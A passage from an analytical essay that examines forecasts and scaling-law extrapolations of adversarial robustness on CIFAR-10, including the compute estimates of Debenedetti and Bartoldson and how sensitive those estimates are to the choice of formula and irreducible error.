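The 2024 figures are harder to reconcile with Steinhardt's reading. By then the video benchmark, which measures capability rather than safety, had also fallen short of its forecast, by 5.5 points compared with 7.3 for robustness. Between June 2022 and June 2024 the video record rose by 2.2 points, while the robustness record rose by 7.1. The two benchmarks that beat their forecasts tested language models and the two that fell short tested computer vision, so a split between language and vision fits the results better than a split between capabilities and safety.

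*Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* suggests that one reason was the shift in attention from images and video to language models in 2022. Forecasters probably did not foresee how much money would go into language models, and they may not have foreseen how little would go into CIFAR-10. The essay's other explanation, which is specific to robustness, is that an attacker who searches for a model's mistakes will usually find some, however much the model improves at ordinary use. Both explanations could be true, and the contest's results can't distinguish between them.

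Forecasters have also overestimated capabilities since then, even for language models. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, participants in a survey by the AI Digest expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. This seven-point miss is about the same size as the robustness miss of 2024, and it does not imply that progress in programming was slow.

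The contest supports only the narrower conclusion that people who extrapolated the rapid gains of 2019 to 2021 expected too much of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and were still expecting too much three years out.

### FAR AI's probabilities

The other recorded forecast with numbers attached is about robustness in general. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR AI, divides the future into three cases according to when adversarial robustness is solved relative to transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that changes the economy and society on a very large scale:

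| Adversarial robustness is solved | Probability |
|---|---|
| before transformative AI | 20% |
| after transformative AI | 45% |
| never | 35% |

"Solved" here means that nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. FAR AI intended this as a low bar, which a system would meet even if an attacker could permanently trick it into handing over 10% more resources in a trade, or could divert most of its resources for a while without lasting damage. The definition has little to do with accuracy at 8/255. A network could reach 95% on CIFAR-10 while larger systems remained open to catastrophic attacks, and larger systems could become safe from such attacks without any network reaching 95%.

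The 20% reflects two possible routes to robustness, a sudden algorithmic insight and continued gradual progress as capabilities improve. FAR AI was sceptical of both because almost a decade of intense research had brought only modest gains. Its researchers also had evidence that skill does not guarantee robustness, having trained an opponent that beat a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo in 97% of games with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

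For the second case, the essay argues that transformative AI would change how much effort goes into the problem. Much of the world economy would depend on vulnerable systems, so spending on defence might rival today's spending on information security, and AI could do part of the research. Attackers would benefit too, but cryptography is a precedent for defenders gaining a lasting advantage. Codebreakers kept up with code makers for decades, until the arrival of ciphers such as AES, which was adopted in 2001 and had withstood twenty years of scrutiny when the essay appeared.

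The case for "never" is that better machine learning helps both attackers and defenders, so the balance between them may not change. Humans are not a counterexample, because some still give everything they own to a cult even though the species evolved under pressure to resist manipulation by other people.

None of these probabilities can be scored yet, because transformative AI has no agreed threshold and waiting can't confirm "never". If transformative AI arrives before robustness is solved, the first case is ruled out, and rescaling the remaining 80% gives a 56% chance (45/80) of an eventual solution and a 44% chance of none. The definition may still be a problem then, because it doesn't clearly distinguish systems that nobody can exploit from systems that nobody happens to be attacking.

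Two remarks in the essay are easier to check. One is that people who expect transformative AI soon should think it unlikely that anyone will solve adversarial robustness in the decade to March 2033. Results on CIFAR-10 have not contradicted this so far. The record rose from 70.69% when the essay came out to 73.71% in April 2026.

The other is that it would be surprising if the systems of 2040 were still vulnerable to attacks from around 2020, though new attacks might well work. AutoAttack, which dates from 2020, still reduced the accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 network from 93.68% to 73.71% in April 2026. Image classifiers therefore have fourteen years to close a gap of about 20 points against an attack that their designers know in full.

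Neither Metaculus nor Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, appears to have hosted a question on robust accuracy, though Metaculus has hosted questions on MATH and MMLU. A market that people could update every week would have shown when forecasters stopped expecting the 2021 trend to continue.

As an alternative, FAR AI proposed comparing how fast robustness and capabilities improve with scale. If robustness improves more slowly, the gap between them will widen as models get larger. If both improve at the same rate, the gap will stay about the same, and if robustness improves faster, the gap will eventually close. In March 2023, FAR AI knew of studies showing that larger networks and more data improve robust accuracy, but it knew of no quantitative scaling law for robust accuracy.

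## The first curves relating robustness to compute, 2022 and 2023

A scaling law for robust accuracy appeared in October 2022. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proposed a general formula for how neural networks change with scale and tested it on dozens of tasks, including adversarial robustness. Caballero later cited that test in reply to the claim that no such law existed. A second curve, fitted to CIFAR-10, followed in December 2023. Extending either curve to 90% accuracy gives a result that depends much more on the choice of formula than on the measurements.

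### Power laws with breaks

Most scaling laws are power laws. If $x$ is the amount of compute (or data, or parameters) and $y$ is the error rate, then

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}.$$

The constant $a$ is the irreducible error. On a graph with logarithmic axes, $y-a$ is a straight line with slope $-c_0$. Caballero and colleagues let the slope change along the way. With one change, their formula amounts to

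$$y = a + \frac{b\,x^{-c_0}}{\big(1+(x/d)^{1/f}\big)^{c_1 f}}.$$

The denominator adds a break at $x=d$, where one straight segment bends into the next. The break changes the slope by $-c_1$, and $f$ determines how gradual it is. Each further break adds another factor of the same form to the denominator, with its own three constants. Suppose $a$ is 0, $c_0$ is 0.1 and there is one break with $c_1=0.2$. Well below the break, ten times as much compute multiplies the error by $10^{-0.1}$, or 0.79. Well above it, the same increase multiplies the error by $10^{-0.3}$, or 0.50. If $c_1$ is negative enough, the error rises again after the break, which a plain power law cannot represent.

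The broken power law's extra flexibility often improves its extrapolations. On a benchmark of ordinary image classification, it extrapolated best on 69% of the tasks, while the next best of the five formulas did so on 14%. On one ImageNet task, its predictions of the error rate were typically off by 0.7%, compared with 13% for a plain power law. But it did worse than the plain power law on a task with a smaller dataset, Caltech101, where it was off by about 19%, compared with about 8%.

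No formula can predict a sharp break that lies well beyond the data. Caballero and colleagues show this with a small network learning to add four-digit numbers. The network's error starts to fall much faster at around 415 training examples, but they could predict the later part of the curve only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a noiseless simulation, they needed points up to about 415. So a curve fitted to today's robust networks can't rule out a sudden improvement or a stall at larger scale.

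### Five ImageNet networks

The robustness data came from *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019), in which Xie and Yuille trained very deep networks on ImageNet against 30 steps of PGD. The attacker had a budget of 16/255, twice the CIFAR-10 standard, but had to make the network produce one particular wrong label, picked at random from the 1,000 classes, which is harder than making it produce any wrong label.

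Going from 152 to 638 layers raised accuracy from 50.3% to 54.8% under 20 steps of PGD, and from 42.2% to 46.7% under 2,000 steps. The stronger attack lowered accuracy by 8.1 points at both depths, so the gain from depth stayed at 4.5 points. Depth helped more than in ordinary training, since going from 152 to 338 layers raised accuracy under the 2,000-step attack by 2.4 points but raised the clean accuracy of ordinary networks by only 0.5.

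Caballero and colleagues plotted the error rate under the 20-step attack against the FLOPs of one forward pass. They fitted their formula to the smaller networks, extrapolated it to the larger ones, and described the extrapolation as accurate.

This was a very easy test. Xie and Yuille list only five depths, so the fit apparently used four points at most. A formula with one break has six constants, and in general infinitely many such curves pass through four points. The range was also narrow, with the deepest network having only about four times as many layers as the shallowest. The scores of the two deepest networks differ by only 0.4 points, so a prediction of no change from 518 layers to 638 would also have looked accurate.

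Data like those from the same five networks are of little use for forecasting distant targets. The table compares four simple formulas, each fitted to match the shallowest and deepest networks exactly. The last column gives the depth at which each formula reaches 90%, as a multiple of 638 layers.

| Formula | 200 layers | 338 layers | 518 layers | Depth for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 51.4% | 53.2% | 54.4% | |
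| Accuracy is a power of depth | 51.1% | 52.8% | 54.1% | 4,000 times |
| Accuracy rises with the logarithm of depth | 51.2% | 52.8% | 54.1% | 75,000 times |
| Error is a power of depth | 51.2% | 52.9% | 54.2% | 8 billion times |
| Error is a power of depth plus 40% irreducible error | 51.4% | 53.1% | 54.3% | never |

All four formulas stay within half a percentage point of every measurement. The one with a ceiling of 60% fits best, but ceilings of 57% and 70% fit nearly as well, and the differences are too small to mean much. The 152-layer network's accuracy varied between 49.8% and 51.0% when only the batch size (the number of images per training step) changed.

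The estimate also depends on the attack. With the accuracies under 2,000 steps of PGD, the logarithmic formula gives a required increase in depth of about a million times instead of 75,000 times.

### 320 networks on CIFAR-10

Debenedetti and colleagues wanted to know how much longer extra compute could keep raising robust accuracy. They varied six things:

- the size of the network (four sizes, from 36 million to 266 million parameters);
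- the activation function (ReLU or a smoother one called GELU);
- the loss (the original adversarial training loss or TRADES);
- the number of attack steps during training (1, 2, 5, 7 or 10);
- the length of training (100 passes through the data without weight averaging, or 400 with it);
- the training images (CIFAR-10 alone, or with a million generated images).

These options allow exactly 320 combinations, so each was apparently run once. The runs took more than 10,000 GPU-hours in total, and the largest used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the smallest.

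Their model predicted accuracy from the recipe, relying mostly on generated data, the loss and the number of parameters. It did well on the 30% of runs they had set aside, but almost every one of those runs closely resembled some of the other 70%, differing perhaps only in the activation function. The test therefore measured interpolation, and it gives little evidence of how well the model would predict the accuracy of networks larger than any in the experiment.

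For the compute curve they divided the range of FLOPs into 19 equal bins and kept the run with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each. They then fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = C \times \text{FLOPs}^{\alpha}$$

and got $C = 50.86$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.76, meaning that it accounts for about three quarters of the variation among the 19 best runs.

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or 1.023, which raises a network's accuracy from 60% to 61.4%. Carbon emissions had an exponent of 0.95, so the same increase in compute multiplies emissions by about nine. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that scaling compute was neither an effective nor an efficient way to make networks robust.

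With the published constants, the formula gives 80% for the largest runs, which took very roughly $5\times10^{19}$ FLOPs, but the best of the 320 networks reached only 60.14%. Debenedetti and colleagues must have counted compute in a larger unit. Using trillions of FLOPs would give 61%, close to the observed figure. The unit affects $C$ but not $\alpha$, and only $\alpha$ is needed to work out how many times more compute a target requires.

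More seriously, they could not reproduce a leading result. One of their combinations matched a published recipe whose designers had reported 63.58%, but their version reached 59.92%. They checked the code, the architecture and the settings without finding the cause, and suggested that leading methods may depend on small details of the training setup.

That shortfall of 3.7 points is larger than the entire effect of compute in the experiment. The fitted curve rises by only about 2.7 points, from 57.4% to 60.1%, over a hundredfold increase in FLOPs, so the missing detail apparently mattered more than that increase. According to the formula, making up 3.7 points would take almost 400 times as much compute.

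### From 71% to 90%

The CIFAR-10 record was 71.07% when the study came out. To find out how much more compute the formula requires for 90%, one divides the two accuracies, which removes $C$:

$$\frac{\text{FLOPs}_{90}}{\text{FLOPs}_{71}} = \left(\frac{90}{71}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, this is $1.268^{100}$, or about $2\times10^{10}$. But the published exponent has only one significant digit, and any value between 0.005 and 0.015 rounds to 0.01. These are the multiples of compute needed, starting from 71%:

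| Exponent α | To reach 80% | To reach 90% | To reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10²⁰ | 6 × 10²⁹ |
| 0.010 | 150,000 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.015 | 2,900 | 7 × 10⁶ | 8 × 10⁹ |

Rounding alone makes the estimate of the compute needed to reach 90% uncertain by a factor of about $5\times10^{13}$. If the compute available for this problem doubled every year and methods stayed the same, reaching 90% would take 23 years with the highest exponent, 34 with the middle one and 68 with the lowest.

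The last column shows that the formula has no ceiling. With enough compute it predicts an accuracy of 100%, and then more than 100%, which is impossible. This need not matter between 57% and 60%, where almost any smooth curve would do, but it matters a great deal at 90%. (Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula with a ceiling a few months later.)

Other formulas without a ceiling below 100% give very different answers. If accuracy gains a fixed number of points with each tenfold increase in compute, about 1.35 on the fitted curve, then going from 71% to 90% would take $10^{14}$ times as much compute. If the error rate instead follows a power law, as in most work on scaling, then cutting it from 29% to 10% would take about $10^{32}$ times as much, since the error on the fitted curve falls from 42.6% to 39.9% over a hundredfold increase. The three formulas are practically indistinguishable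 over the range of the experiment.

The starting point is also questionable, because none of the 320 networks came near 71%. From the best of them, at 60.14%, the formula with $\alpha=0.01$ requires a factor of $3\times10^{17}$ to reach 90%. Starting from 71% assumes that a better recipe raises the whole curve and leaves the exponent unchanged.

That assumption is probably wrong. The two networks that Gowal and colleagues trained with outside photographs scored 62.76% and 65.87%. They had the same designs as the smallest and largest networks in the 2023 experiment. The larger one needs 7.4 times as much compute per forward pass, so if both were trained for equally long, the exponent is about 0.024. With that exponent, going from 71% to 90% would take only 18,000 times as much compute, though two networks are weak evidence. Debenedetti and colleagues likewise found that accuracy improved faster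 with compute when they added generated images.

They also fixed the number of those images at a million, all from one source, while Wang and colleagues' 70.69% came from 50 million better ones and the largest of these network designs. By the formula, going from 60.14% to 70.69% through compute alone would take ten million times as many FLOPs. One of the most compute-intensive kinds of run took 16 days on a machine with four GPUs, so this would have taken the same machine more than 400,000 years. The experiment is good evidence that compute added little robustness with these recipes and this data, but poor evidence about how much compute it would take to reach 90% with the recipes that held the record.

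### A formula that reaches zero

A later study gives a far more optimistic curve. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models on altered ImageNet pictures. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly labelled images that a model gets wrong after the alteration, and found

$$\text{attack success (\%)} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}).$$

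In this formula, every tenfold increase in model size lowers attack success by 13.4 percentage points. The line reaches zero at about $3.5\times10^{10}$ parameters, only twelve times the size of the largest model tested, which had 2.92 billion. Beyond that point the formula predicts a negative success rate, the same defect as a power law that passes 100% accuracy. It is not especially accurate within the tested range either. For the most robust model, which has 1.14 billion parameters, the formula gives 19.9%, but the measured rate was 10.3%.

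Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted attack success to the number of training images, and this extrapolation depends heavily on which models are included. With all 36 models, the line reached zero attack success at about $4\times10^{17}$ images. When they fitted models trained on web-crawled images separately from the rest, the two lines reached zero at $7.65\times10^{15}$ and $2.63\times10^{14}$ images, the lower of which is about 1,500 times smaller than the figure for all 36 models.

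Larger models also tend to be trained on more data, so a fit to one partly measures the effect of the other. When Zimmerli and colleagues included both in the fit, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered attack success by 12.5 points and a tenfold increase in data lowered it by only 0.5.

The formula cannot forecast robust accuracy, however well it fits, because it describes an average over alterations that nobody optimised against the model. These alterations include random colour and brightness changes, translucent geometric masks, objects pasted onto new backgrounds, blur and noise, and renditions such as paintings and embroidery. Robust accuracy depends on the worst change the attacker can find for each image. Suppose five alterations each fool a model on a different fifth of the images. Their average success rate is 20%, but an attacker who can choose among them for each image succeeds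 every time.

The averages hide differences between attacks. Attacks on one model succeeded 24.0% of the time on average, but a mask of fairly opaque circles fooled it on 87.7% of the images it had labelled correctly. The circles were the same for every model, and an attacker who followed the model's gradient could presumably do more damage with changes that are much harder to see.

None of the 36 models was adversarially trained against small pixel changes, and networks without such training typically lose nearly all their accuracy under PGD. A model with 35 billion parameters could withstand every mask and blur in the study and still have a robust accuracy close to zero. Zimmerli and colleagues left gradient-based attacks to future work, so we can't tell from their data whether size alone would help against such attacks.

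## The 2024 estimate that human-level robustness needs 10^30 operations

Bartoldson and colleagues investigated whether a lack of compute could explain why classifiers still often failed on attacked CIFAR-10 images in 2024. They trained 238 networks, fitted a formula to the results, and estimated that matching human accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, even with unlimited perfect training images. Their formula has an accuracy ceiling below 100%, unlike the power law Debenedetti and colleagues had fitted a few months earlier. It describes affordable training runs well, but the $10^{30}$ estimate depends on the height of that ceiling, which the data do not determine.

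### The training runs

They used eight WideResNets, the type of network behind most earlier records, with 6 to 316 million parameters. For the fits, every network trained on generated CIFAR-10 images only and saw almost every image just once, so the results show what one more new image is worth. The images came from three generators: EDM, PFGM++ and DG. EDM, a diffusion model, produces worse pictures when it takes fewer steps, which gave Bartoldson and colleagues seven levels of image quality:

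| Generator | Steps | FID | Largest training set | Use in the main fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 5 | 35.54 | 30 million | left out |
| EDM | 6 | 14.26 | 30 million | test |
| EDM | 7 | 6.79 | 100 million | effect of quality |
| EDM | 10 | 2.48 | 30 million | effect of quality |
| EDM | 20 | 1.82 | 100 million | effect of quality |
| PFGM++ | 18 | 1.76 | 100 million | test |
| DG | 20 | 1.65 | 100 million | effects of network size and data |

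FID scores how closely generated images match real ones, and 0 is a perfect match. The smallest training sets had 5 million images.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained all the networks with the TRADES loss against ten steps of PGD. They then measured the same loss on the test images, and accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. The 40-step attack needs much less compute than AutoAttack and gives accuracies about one point higher.

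### A loss formula with a term for image quality

The main formula has the form that an earlier study used for language models:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and it shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. The second term is the loss due to limited data, and it shrinks towards zero as $D$ grows. $E'$ is the irreducible error, the loss that remains when both $N$ and $D$ are infinite.

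In the language-model version, all the constants are fixed. Bartoldson and colleagues let two of them depend on image quality:

$$E' = E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}, \qquad B' = B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}$$

With perfect images, FID is 0 and the brackets equal 1, so $E'$ and $B'$ reduce to $E$ and $B$. The fitted constants are

$$A=6.69,\quad B=9.89,\quad E=0.48,\quad \alpha=0.24,\quad \beta=0.23,\quad \epsilon=0.16,\quad \zeta=-0.28.$$

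Worse images raise the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because ε is positive. They also shrink the data term, because ζ is negative, so adding more of them lowers the loss by less.

A straight line fitted to the DG runs converts loss into accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

For the seven-step EDM images, which have an FID of 6.79, $E'$ is 0.48 × 7.79^0.16 = 0.667. A network trained on them could therefore reach at most 75.8% accuracy, regardless of its size or the number of training images. The limit is 83.7% for DG images and 89.8% for perfect images.

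### Dividing compute between network and data

Training compute is nearly proportional to $N$ times $D$:

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822\,ND$$

For language models the usual factor is 6. Every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per word fragment, and a training step needs about three times the compute of a forward pass. A WideResNet applies each weight at many positions in the image. Its layers come in three groups, which work on grids of 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 positions, and each group has about four times as many weights as the one before. A weight is therefore used at an average of

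$$\frac{1\times1024 + 4\times256 + 16\times64}{21} \approx 146$$

positions. Adversarial training costs 27 forward passes per step, and 27 × 2 × 146 is about 7,900, within about 1% of the measured factor.

With a fixed budget, a larger network has to train on fewer images. To find the best division, let $K$ be the budget divided by 7822, so that $D = K/N$, and substitute this into the loss:

$$L = A N^{-\alpha} + B' K^{-\beta} N^{\beta} + E'$$

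Setting the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero gives $\alpha A N^{-\alpha} = \beta B' D^{-\beta}$. At the best division, then, a 1% larger network and 1% more images would lower the loss equally. Solving for $N$ and $D$ gives

$$N^* = G\,K^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D^* = G^{-1}K^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B'}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}.$$

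Since α and β are almost equal, both exponents are close to one half, and a hundred times as much compute should go into a network about ten times larger and about ten times as many images. Along this best path, the part of the loss above $E'$ falls in proportion to

$$\text{FLOPs}^{-\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}} = \text{FLOPs}^{-0.117}.$$

Ten times as much compute removes 24% of the reducible loss. Removing half of it takes about 370 times as much compute.

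### One prediction by hand

The record network of 2024 was a WideResNet-94-16, which has 94 layers, each 16 times the basic width, and 366 million parameters in all. It trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. Taking the FID as 1.65, the terms are:

- network size: $6.69 / 366{,}000{,}000^{0.24} = 6.69/113.6 = 0.059$;
- data: $B' = 9.89 \times 2.65^{-0.28} = 7.53$, and $7.53/500{,}000{,}000^{0.23} = 7.53/100.2 = 0.075$;
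- irreducible: $0.48 \times 2.65^{0.16} = 0.561$.

The total loss is 0.695, which the straight line converts to 73.6%. AutoAttack would normally give about a point less, so the formula implies roughly 72.6%. The network's measured accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%. One in eight of its training images was a real CIFAR-10 photograph, an advantage the formula leaves out. The published constants have only two or three digits, and rounding alone could move the prediction by a point or more.

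This is a good result for the formula. The record run took about $1.4\times10^{21}$ FLOPs, nearly six times as much as the largest run used in the main fit. But Bartoldson and colleagues did not publish the predicted accuracy before training the network, so the result is a check after the fact, not a forecast.

### Three ways of fitting

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the runs in two other ways. The simplest ignores image quality. For a single generator, they took the lowest loss that any network reached at each level of compute and fitted a power law to these points. This envelope fit has no irreducible error.

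The third method is a formula for data of limited quality:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \left(\frac{B}{D} + \big(Q\times\mathrm{FID}\big)^{\kappa/\beta}\right)^{\beta} + E'$$

In this bottleneck formula, a network stops benefiting from new images once $B/D$ is small compared with the term containing FID. If the images are better, the network can benefit from more of them before reaching that point. The formula fits runs from all seven generators, including the worst one, which the main formula fits poorly.

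To compare the methods, they computed the loss each one predicts for $10^{25}$ FLOPs. The accuracies here come from applying the straight line above to those losses and to the irreducible error:

| Method | Loss at 10²⁵ FLOPs, PFGM++ images | Accuracy | Loss at 10²⁵ FLOPs, perfect images | Accuracy | Ceiling, perfect images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 0.50 | 88.3% | | | none |
| Main formula | 0.61 | 80.0% | 0.53 | 86.0% | 89.8% |
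| Bottleneck formula | 0.63 | 78.5% | 0.56 | 83.8% | 86.8% |

Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that all three methods give similar results. This is fair for network size, which should grow as compute to the power of 0.56 according to the envelope fit on PFGM++ images and 0.48 according to the main formula. (With the worst EDM images the exponent rises to 0.73, because more bad data helps little and the compute is better spent on the network.) But the methods predict very different accuracies at large amounts of compute, with a gap of ten points at $10^{25}$ FLOPs using the same images.

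The two formulas with a ceiling also differ more outside the range of the data than within it. For the record network, the bottleneck formula gives 73.0%, 0.6 points below the main formula. With infinite compute and the same images, it gives 78.7%, five points below.

Bartoldson and colleagues tested the main formula on held-out runs, which used PFGM++ and six-step EDM images, and report that it predicted the losses accurately. The six-step EDM images have an FID of 14.26, about twice that of the worst images in the fit, so the test required some extrapolation in image quality, but none in network size or the number of images.

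They also left out runs in which a network with under 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images, which removed 12 of the 40 DG runs. Small networks did worse on large datasets than the formula predicts. Putting these runs back raises $E$ from 0.48 to 0.49 and lowers the ceiling for perfect images from 89.8% to 89.0%.

### A smaller network and a new record

All three methods implied that the previous record network, by Wang and colleagues, was too large for its compute budget and had trained on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training new networks sized between the values that at least two methods recommended.

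| Network | Parameters | Training compute | AutoAttack accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, previous record of this type | 267 million | | 70.69% | |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | same as above | 71.59% | 93.11% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | about 7 times as much | 73.71% | 93.68% |

The 79-million-parameter network is the clearest evidence that the fits are useful. It was trained with the same compute as a network more than three times larger, but it processed more than three times as many images and scored 0.9 points higher. According to the main formula, achieving that gain by adding compute alone would have taken nearly twice as much. The fits had also excluded small networks trained on a lot of good data, so this result suggests that their recommendations hold slightly outside the range they covered.

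Another network was trained on 300 million generated images, each used once, and no real CIFAR-10 photographs. It reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, which also beat the previous record.

Bartoldson and colleagues calculated that a network half the recommended size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss, so the smaller network is worthwhile for anyone who plans to run it often.

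### From the formula to 10^30

Bartoldson and colleagues took human-level accuracy to be 90.46%, an estimate from a small study in which three members of their team labelled attacked images. The table shows what the main formula predicts for increasing amounts of compute, always divided in the best way between network and data:

| FLOPs | Accuracy with DG images | Accuracy with perfect images |
|---|---|---|
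| 10²¹ | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| 10²² | 75.7% | 80.6% |
| 10²⁴ | 79.1% | 84.4% |
| 10²⁶ | 81.0% | 86.7% |
| 10²⁸ | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| 10³⁰ | 82.8% | 88.7% |
| infinite | 83.7% | 89.8% |

With perfect images, increasing compute from $10^{21}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOPs adds 2.8 points, but increasing it from $10^{30}$ to $10^{31}$ would add only a quarter of a point. The estimate assumes perfect images because no amount of compute brings the curve near human level with existing ones.

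Even with perfect images, the accuracy calculated from the published constants never reaches 90.46%. Rounding of $E$ doesn't explain this, since any value that rounds to 0.48 puts the ceiling between 89.4% and 90.1%. The paper refers to its main chart for the $10^{30}$ figure, and on such a chart the curve at that point is close to the line for human accuracy. The figure was therefore probably read off the chart where the curve has nearly reached its ceiling, rather than calculated from an equation.

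Bartoldson and colleagues convert $10^{30}$ FLOPs into about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 H100 or MI300 GPUs, the leading AI chips of the time. NVIDIA lists 989 trillion operations per second for the H100 in the number format they assumed, TF32. At that speed the computation would take only 1,280 years. But the 989 trillion applies to networks in which half the weights are zero in a pattern that the chip can skip, and NVIDIA's datasheet gives half that speed without it. At 494.5 trillion, the result is

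$$\frac{10^{30}}{25{,}000 \times 4.945\times10^{14}} = 8.1\times10^{10}\ \text{seconds} \approx 2{,}560\ \text{years}.$$

That rounds to 3,000, so the arithmetic is right if the GPUs always run at full speed. In practice they would be slower.

Training the record network would take about 34 days on a single H100 at the same speed. The $10^{30}$ run would use 700 million times as much compute to train a network with about 2.8 trillion parameters on about 45 trillion images.

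$10^{30}$ operations is less remote when compared with the compute used to train language models. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOPs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, repeats a New York Times figure of nearly $10^{27}$ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These two runs used about 350,000 and 700,000 times as much compute as the CIFAR-10 record, and $10^{30}$ is another 1,000 to 2,000 times larger. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued from $10^{27}$, training runs would reach $10^{30}$ FLOPs in a little over four years. The largest data centre Epoch AI knows of equals about 700,000 H100s, which would cut the 2,560 years to about 90. The figure of "thousands of years" therefore depends on the choice of 25,000 GPUs, though it's hard to imagine anyone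 spending the world's largest training budget on CIFAR-10.

### A target on the ceiling

Halving the distance between the target accuracy and the ceiling takes about 370 times as much compute, and reaching the ceiling itself would take an infinite amount. A target of 90.46% with a ceiling of about 90% is therefore the worst case for this kind of extrapolation.

The table shows how the compute needed to reach 90.46% with perfect images changes with the irreducible error $E$. The third column changes only $E$ and keeps the other constants fixed. This is too optimistic, because the curve would no longer fit the measured losses if only $E$ were lowered. The last column also adjusts the other constants so that the curve keeps its height and slope at $10^{21}$ FLOPs.

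| Irreducible error E | Ceiling | FLOPs, other constants fixed | FLOPs, curve unchanged near 10²¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 (bottleneck formula) | 86.8% | never | never |
| 0.48 (main formula) | 89.8% | never | never |
| 0.47 | 90.5% | 5 × 10⁴⁰ | 10⁴² |
| 0.46 | 91.3% | 9 × 10³⁰ | 5 × 10³² |
| 0.45 | 92.0% | 4 × 10²⁸ | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| 0.44 | 92.8% | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| 0.42 | 94.3% | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁸ |
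| 0.40 | 95.8% | 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁷ |

Lowering $E$ from 0.48 to 0.46 makes an impossible target possible, and lowering it from 0.47 to 0.46 cuts the required operations by a factor of billions. The method cannot reliably distinguish values this close together. The main fit gives 0.48, the same fit with the dropped runs restored gives 0.49, and the bottleneck formula gives 0.52. Bartoldson and colleagues list the constants without error bars, but other researchers could calculate the error bars using the official code release, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Adversarial Robustness Limits*, which includes what is needed to derive the scaling laws.

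The compute estimate for a lower target is much less sensitive to $E$. Reaching 85% with perfect images takes about $3\times10^{24}$ FLOPs if $E$ is 0.48 and $2\times10^{23}$ if it is 0.46, a factor of about ten.

The envelope fit has no irreducible error, so it sets no ceiling on robustness. Extended past its loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ FLOPs, it reaches the loss that corresponds to 90.46% at roughly $5\times10^{25}$ FLOPs, a tenth of the compute for Grok 4, using PFGM++ images that already exist. There is good reason to distrust the fit at this distance, because it eventually predicts a loss of zero. But depending on the formula, the same training runs support either the conclusion that human-level robustness needs less compute than today's largest language models or the conclusion that no finite amount of compute is enough.

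The conclusion that scaling these methods is impractical holds up much better than the estimate of 10^30 operations. Even the lowest entry in the table is about 700 times the compute of the record run, and the lowest entry in the more realistic last column is four million times that compute.

### Images that nobody can make

The ceiling for perfect images is an extrapolation, since the best generator in the experiment had an FID of 1.65. The main formula raises the ceiling from 83.7% at that FID to 89.8% at an FID of 0. This six-point increase comes entirely from the expression $1+\mathrm{FID}$, in which the 1 was chosen for convenience, not measured.

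Suppose we replace the 1 with 0.5 and adjust the other constants to keep the irreducible error the same at FID 1.65 and 6.79, the ends of the range used in the fit. The formula hardly changes between those points, and the ceiling at FID 2.48 moves by only a tenth of a point. At FID 0, however, the ceiling rises from 89.8% to 91.5%. Using 2 instead, with the same adjustment, lowers it to 88.4%. Reaching 90.46% takes about $10^{30}$ FLOPs with 0.5, which happens to be the published figure, but is impossible with 1 or 2.

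FID is also an imperfect measure of how useful generated images are for training a robust network, because it compares summary statistics of two sets of images. A generator that reproduced the 50,000 training photographs would score close to 0 against them but give a network nothing new to learn from. Getting close to the predicted benefit would require 45 trillion different images from the same distribution as the real ones.

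### Nine orders of magnitude

The runs behind the main fit ranged from about $2\times10^{17}$ to $2.5\times10^{20}$ FLOPs, a factor of a thousand. The estimate extrapolates to four billion times the compute of the largest run. It implies a network about 9,000 times larger than any in the fit and a dataset 450,000 times larger. A formula fitted to three orders of magnitude can easily miss a bend in the curve over the next nine or ten, as Caballero and colleagues showed with much simpler tasks.

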